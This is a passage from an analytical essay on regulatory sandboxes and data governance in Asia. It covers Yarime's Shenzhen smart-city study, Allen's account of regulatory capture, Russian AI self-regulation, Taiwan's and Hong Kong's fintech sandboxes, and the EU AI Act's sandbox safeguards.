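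The paper also concludes that residents are "not necessarily" well informed about what data the city collects, how it processes the data and why. This is plausible, but a study without resident interviews can't show how much they know. According to the paper, technology companies build the platforms but don't collect the data, and they hand over control once a system is stable. This account of Tencent's role also needs caution, because much of it comes from the Tencent employee, who had an obvious interest in describing the company's access as limited.

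The paper treats China's Data Security Law as the counterpart of the EU's data protection regulation and describes the Chinese law's penalties as weak. It doesn't mention China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, which is the closer counterpart and allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover.

A year later, *Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* (Yarime, 2024), a four-page brief based on the journal version of the study, put more emphasis on the government's power. Yarime argues that asking citizens for consent is necessary but not enough to restrain the authorities. The laws are unclear about who checks whether the government has misused data, and the process is so opaque that misuse would be hard to detect or prosecute. The brief presents no new interviews, so this is an argument about institutions, not a finding that officials misused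 data. The argument also applies to city trials elsewhere, because a city government that hosts a trial often wants the data for itself.

Yarime's later public statements add little on consent or sandboxes. The journal *Data & Policy*, where Yarime is an editor, featured an interview on 18 September 2024. HKUST's *Professor Masaru Yarime Discusses Data-Driven Innovation in Recent Interview* (2025) says the interview was about using research and data analysis to make better policy, and mentions neither consent nor sandboxes. A 2025 article in the same journal is more relevant. According to a publication list on Luma, an events site, it covers an international survey by Veronica Li, Yarime and three colleagues on sharing personal health data and app design. Researchers can at least use such a survey to ask people directly about their data, which the Shenzhen study did not do.

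## Capture and weak accountability

Cities that host trials often want the data for themselves, and ministries often depend on the company for evidence. Both may find it hard to judge the company impartially, which creates risks of regulatory capture and weak accountability. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Accountability is weak when nobody outside a trial can make the people in charge explain their decisions or sanction them for bad ones.

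Capture and weak accountability can each occur without the other. An honest regulator that publishes nothing may make good decisions, but no one can check them. A captured regulator may publish every document and still approve whatever the industry asks for, so publication alone will not end capture, though secrecy makes it harder to detect.

### From entry to exit

Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 article in a Georgetown law journal, draws mainly on experience with fintech to describe how both problems arise. At entry, the regulator sees only firms that volunteer, so it learns nothing from companies that already comply with the law or from those that insist it does not apply to them. It then chooses among the volunteers, often with few established criteria. Vague criteria help well-connected firms and leave a rejected firm with no way to show that the regulator treated it unfairly.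 Admission can be worth a lot of money, because investors may see it as the regulator's endorsement.

During the test, officials may learn about the technology mostly from the company that sells it and gradually adopt its worldview. Allen calls this "cognitive capture". It can happen without bribes or threats, and it is more likely when officials lack the technical knowledge to challenge the company. UN ESCAP's *AI for Social Good Summit Report* (2020) quotes a similar concern from Samar Verma of the Ford Foundation, who took part in the summit where Yarime discussed sandboxes. Verma said that most governments in developing countries depend on private AI developers to understand questions about AI, including regulation.

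A sandbox adds a further pressure, because a regulator that has picked a firm wants the firm to do well. The regulator may become what the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, whom Allen cites, calls a "cheerleader". The firm also has a large say in the terms of its test, and the people affected may never learn those terms. For example, a bus passenger can't object to a missing privacy safeguard if the city and the company privately agreed to drop it.

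Allen's best example of trouble when firms leave a sandbox comes from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied provincial sandboxes for crypto trading platforms. The platforms were supposed to meet the ordinary securities rules when they left, but they still could not comply. By then they had customers and staff with a stake in their survival. The regulators had to choose between effectively shutting the platforms down and making their exemptions permanent, and they chose permanent exemptions. Sarro also found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had hurt enough consumers to attract public attention.

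The Canadian regulators may have been captured, or they may have judged that closing the platforms would hurt customers more than leaving them open. To tell these apart, an outsider would need the regulators' reasons and the evidence they used.

Some regulators have a reason to favour industry before any firm applies to a sandbox. At a later session of the 2020 summit, David Hardoon, an adviser to a Philippine bank, described Singapore's central bank as both the chief financial regulator and a hub for developing the financial sector. Japan's sandbox now falls under a law whose purpose is to strengthen industrial competitiveness. Neither fact shows capture, and Allen accepts that regulators have a stronger case for promoting innovation if legislators have told them to. But Allen considers such mandates a mistake, because "innovation" is vague enough to justify weakening almost any rule.

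### Papyshev and Yarime on Russia

This account of the risks comes from Allen, not from Yarime's 2020 chapter. Yarime has examined companies' influence on regulators in two works with Gleb Papyshev on AI policy in Russia. The first, *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), draws on 50 interviews with policymakers, academics and representatives of AI companies. Russia had chosen to govern AI mostly through unenforceable ethical principles, which it left companies to apply to themselves. Papyshev and Yarime found that large Russian technology companies had strongly influenced this policy and got concrete regulatory measures removed from it.

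Local firms also benefited from the government's effort to build an IT sector that could withstand foreign sanctions, which included lifting regulatory barriers for Russian companies. Papyshev and Yarime call the self-regulation policy a "regulatory gift". It differs from capture because the government gave it deliberately, believing that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. Stricter lobbying rules would do little to prevent such a gift, since the government already agrees with the lobbyists.

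The second work is a book chapter, Papyshev and Yarime's *The challenges of industry self-regulation of AI in emerging economies* (2023), based on fieldwork in Russia in 2021 and 2022. It lists five problems: too little technical expertise in government, a lack of civil liberties, close ties between the public and private sectors, weak motivation to develop AI ethically, and protectionism towards the local IT industry. It then takes three remedies from the ways governments limit capture:

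- more balanced and diverse competition among the groups that try to influence policy
- reform of the institutions in which regulators work
- outside checks on the regulatory process

Both works concern self-regulation, so applying them to sandboxes is an inference. The first remedy might mean giving consumer groups and rival firms a say in the design of a test. The second might mean moving admission decisions away from an agency that also promotes the industry, and the third might mean letting auditors or courts examine those decisions. Sandboxes also differ from self-regulation because a regulator supervises the firm and can usually stop the test, which should make abuse less likely if the regulator is willing to use that power. The interviews are good evidence that companies shaped Russian policy, but not of how much harm followed, and Russia's weak civil liberties make it a poor guide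 to Japan.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the closest example in Asia of alleged capture in an actual sandbox. Its legislature passed a fintech sandbox law in late 2017, and Karen Yu, the legislator who initiated it, said the law would break down barriers between technology and financial firms. According to *Reassessing the role of fintech regulatory sandboxes in Asia Pacific*, an article by the consultancy Kapronasia, a committee was supposed to decide within 60 days whether an application qualified, but start-ups reported that slow reviews were normal. By May 2024, very few firms had taken part. The regulator had last reported a new entrant in November 2020, when it let Joinvest test a platform for buying bonds as a group.

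Kapronasia suggests that established financial institutions, which have close relationships with Taiwan's regulators, "may have used their clout" to shape the sandbox's rules and limit disruption. If so, firms outside the sandbox captured the regulator. Allen's cheerleading regulator is too lenient with the firms it admits. A regulator that protects established banks would instead make entry hard and tests restrictive, so strict rules do not prove that a regulator is independent.

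The evidence for the claim is weak, however. Kapronasia offers only its own observation and names no bank, meeting or changed clause. The article also cites a Taiwanese research report from November 2021, but only for a British fintech firm's view that its contacts in Britain and Singapore responded to entrepreneurs more actively than those in Taiwan. A slow regulator might be captured, but it might also be cautious or short of staff, and Kapronasia calls Taiwan one of Asia's more conservative financial markets. Comparing the drafts of the 2017 law and its regulations with what the banks asked for would be a much better test.

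Hong Kong's 2016 sandbox raises the same question, because a start-up that needed a bank to bring it in could, in principle, have been relying on a future competitor for access. The city's newer sandbox for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, creates the opposite risk. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority announced it in March 2024 for firms with a genuine interest in issuing stablecoins, and wanted to exchange views with them on how to regulate the business. The regulator could learn a lot from these firms, but they all stand to benefit from rules that suit issuers.

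### The case against sandboxes, and replies

Allen argues more broadly that ten years of sandboxes have produced almost no hard evidence of public benefit. The first assessment came from Britain's FCA, which reviewed its own scheme in 2017 and reported four successes. Three match the benefits in Yarime's 2019 newspaper article almost item for item and, as Allen points out, mainly help the firms. The fourth was that the FCA could help build in consumer safeguards.

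Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, later did a more independent study of British sandbox firms. They looked at the firms' access to capital, survival and patents, and concluded that the sandbox helped young fintech companies raise money and innovate. They warned that this did not prove an overall gain in welfare, since sandboxes can cost public money and governments have other aims, such as financial stability.

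Allen also doubts that regulators need to relax rules to learn. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance, written with a Cambridge research centre, found that regulators could settle most of the questions that sandbox tests raised without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An advice office might do much of the same work for less, and a lighter licence for low-risk business would be open to every firm, not only those admitted to a sandbox. Ofgem's experience in Britain and the heavy use of Japan's Grey Zone rulings fit this argument.

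Defenders answer that ordinary legislation is too slow. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, noted in 2023 that the EU had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT, and was still debating it. Ringe argued that officials can adjust a sandbox quickly, and that a controlled test can reveal dangers before consumers meet them. The data-policy think tank CIPL (2025) takes a similar view and wants to make sandboxes a "cornerstone" of regulation that favours innovation. The Datasphere Initiative adds that a sandbox encourages firms outside it to make more responsible choices, which is plausible but is an advocate's claim and would be hard to verify. The OECD is more selective and would give priority to projects with substantial risks and a real chance of improving the rules.

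None of this directly addresses capture, and speed may worsen it if officials have less time to consult anyone but the applicant. A better reply is that Allen's alternatives carry the same risk. Officials in an advice office also hear mainly from companies, and may leave less of a public record than a formal trial with a written plan. Allen concedes that informal tools reduce the public's chances to take part and weaken officials' duty to give reasons, but thinks sandboxes are likely to be worse in this respect.

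The criticism also applies unevenly in Asia. Allen objects most to relaxing the law for selected firms, and hardly any of the Japanese tests did that. When Japan later changed its scooter law, it changed it for every company, which avoided the patchwork of private exemptions that Sarro found in Canada. Allen also cites Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy's argument that loosening rules makes more sense in staid industries than in those that already innovate a lot. Several of the Japanese trials, including those for pharmacies and property contracts, were in staid industries.

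Allen's argument that generative AI offers limited benefits has dated, since it relies on examples from 2024 such as a model that miscounted the letters in a word. The article's argument about how regulators behave does not depend on those examples.

Cross-border sandboxes have a poor record, which is a concern for Yarime's 2019 proposal for one in the Greater Bay Area. In October 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited applications for cross-border tests. Twenty-three regulators took part, and each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every jurisdiction it chose. The network received 38 applications, but only nine firms passed the assessment and two reached a live test. By the time Allen wrote, no second round had followed. A Greater Bay Area sandbox would have to work across the separate legal systems of mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and residents would also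 need to know which of the three governments was accountable for a trial that went wrong.

### Safeguards

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is a useful benchmark because it puts several safeguards into law. It gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have an AI sandbox running, alone or with other states. Entry criteria must be transparent and fair, and applicants should get a decision within three months.

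The Asian schemes have some of this. Singapore's financial sandbox has published guidelines, and Japan's expert committee is a real outside check on the ministry, though it is also part of the government. Hong Kong's 2016 rule on who could enter was clear, but that didn't help start-ups that couldn't find a partner bank.

The Act keeps firms liable for damage they cause to others during a test, so an injured person can still seek compensation. Firms that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines under the Act. In Japan, ordinary liability law presumably applies, since nearly all the tests have to comply with existing law. Singapore and Hong Kong add consumer protections to their fintech trials, but a cap on the number of customers limits how many people can lose money without determining who compensates them.

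The Act also requires the authority to write an exit report on each trial's activities, results and lessons. The public can read the report only if both the firm and the authority agree, so either can keep an embarrassing one private. Authorities must still publish annual reports or summaries of them. The Datasphere Initiative acknowledges that organisers often struggle to share results because some are sensitive. Dennis Wong, a Singapore official, told a UN internet forum that the findings of sandbox experiments are published, according to Digital Watch's *Sandboxes for Data Governance* (2023). The session was about data, so his statement may not cover the financial sandbox, and published findings need not include the terms of a test or the reasons for admitting a firm. Japan publishes a list of approved projects, but the unexplained outcome of the bottle-label trial shows that a list isn't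 enough. It is less clear what Hong Kong publishes about individual trials.

Independent evaluation is the weakest point everywhere. The Act does not require an outside evaluator for each trial, and the three Asian schemes do not appear to either. Yarime has at least stressed the need for assessment. According to HKUST's (2024) summary, a collection of articles that he edited mentions sandboxes among the approaches under consideration and calls it vital to assess how such policies affect innovation and society's concerns. The summary does not specify who should carry out the assessment.

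Japan would be a good place to start looking for capture, because every applicant has to propose how the rule might change. An outside researcher with access to the applicants' plans could compare each proposal with the rule the ministry eventually wrote and see how often the ministry simply adopted the company's version.
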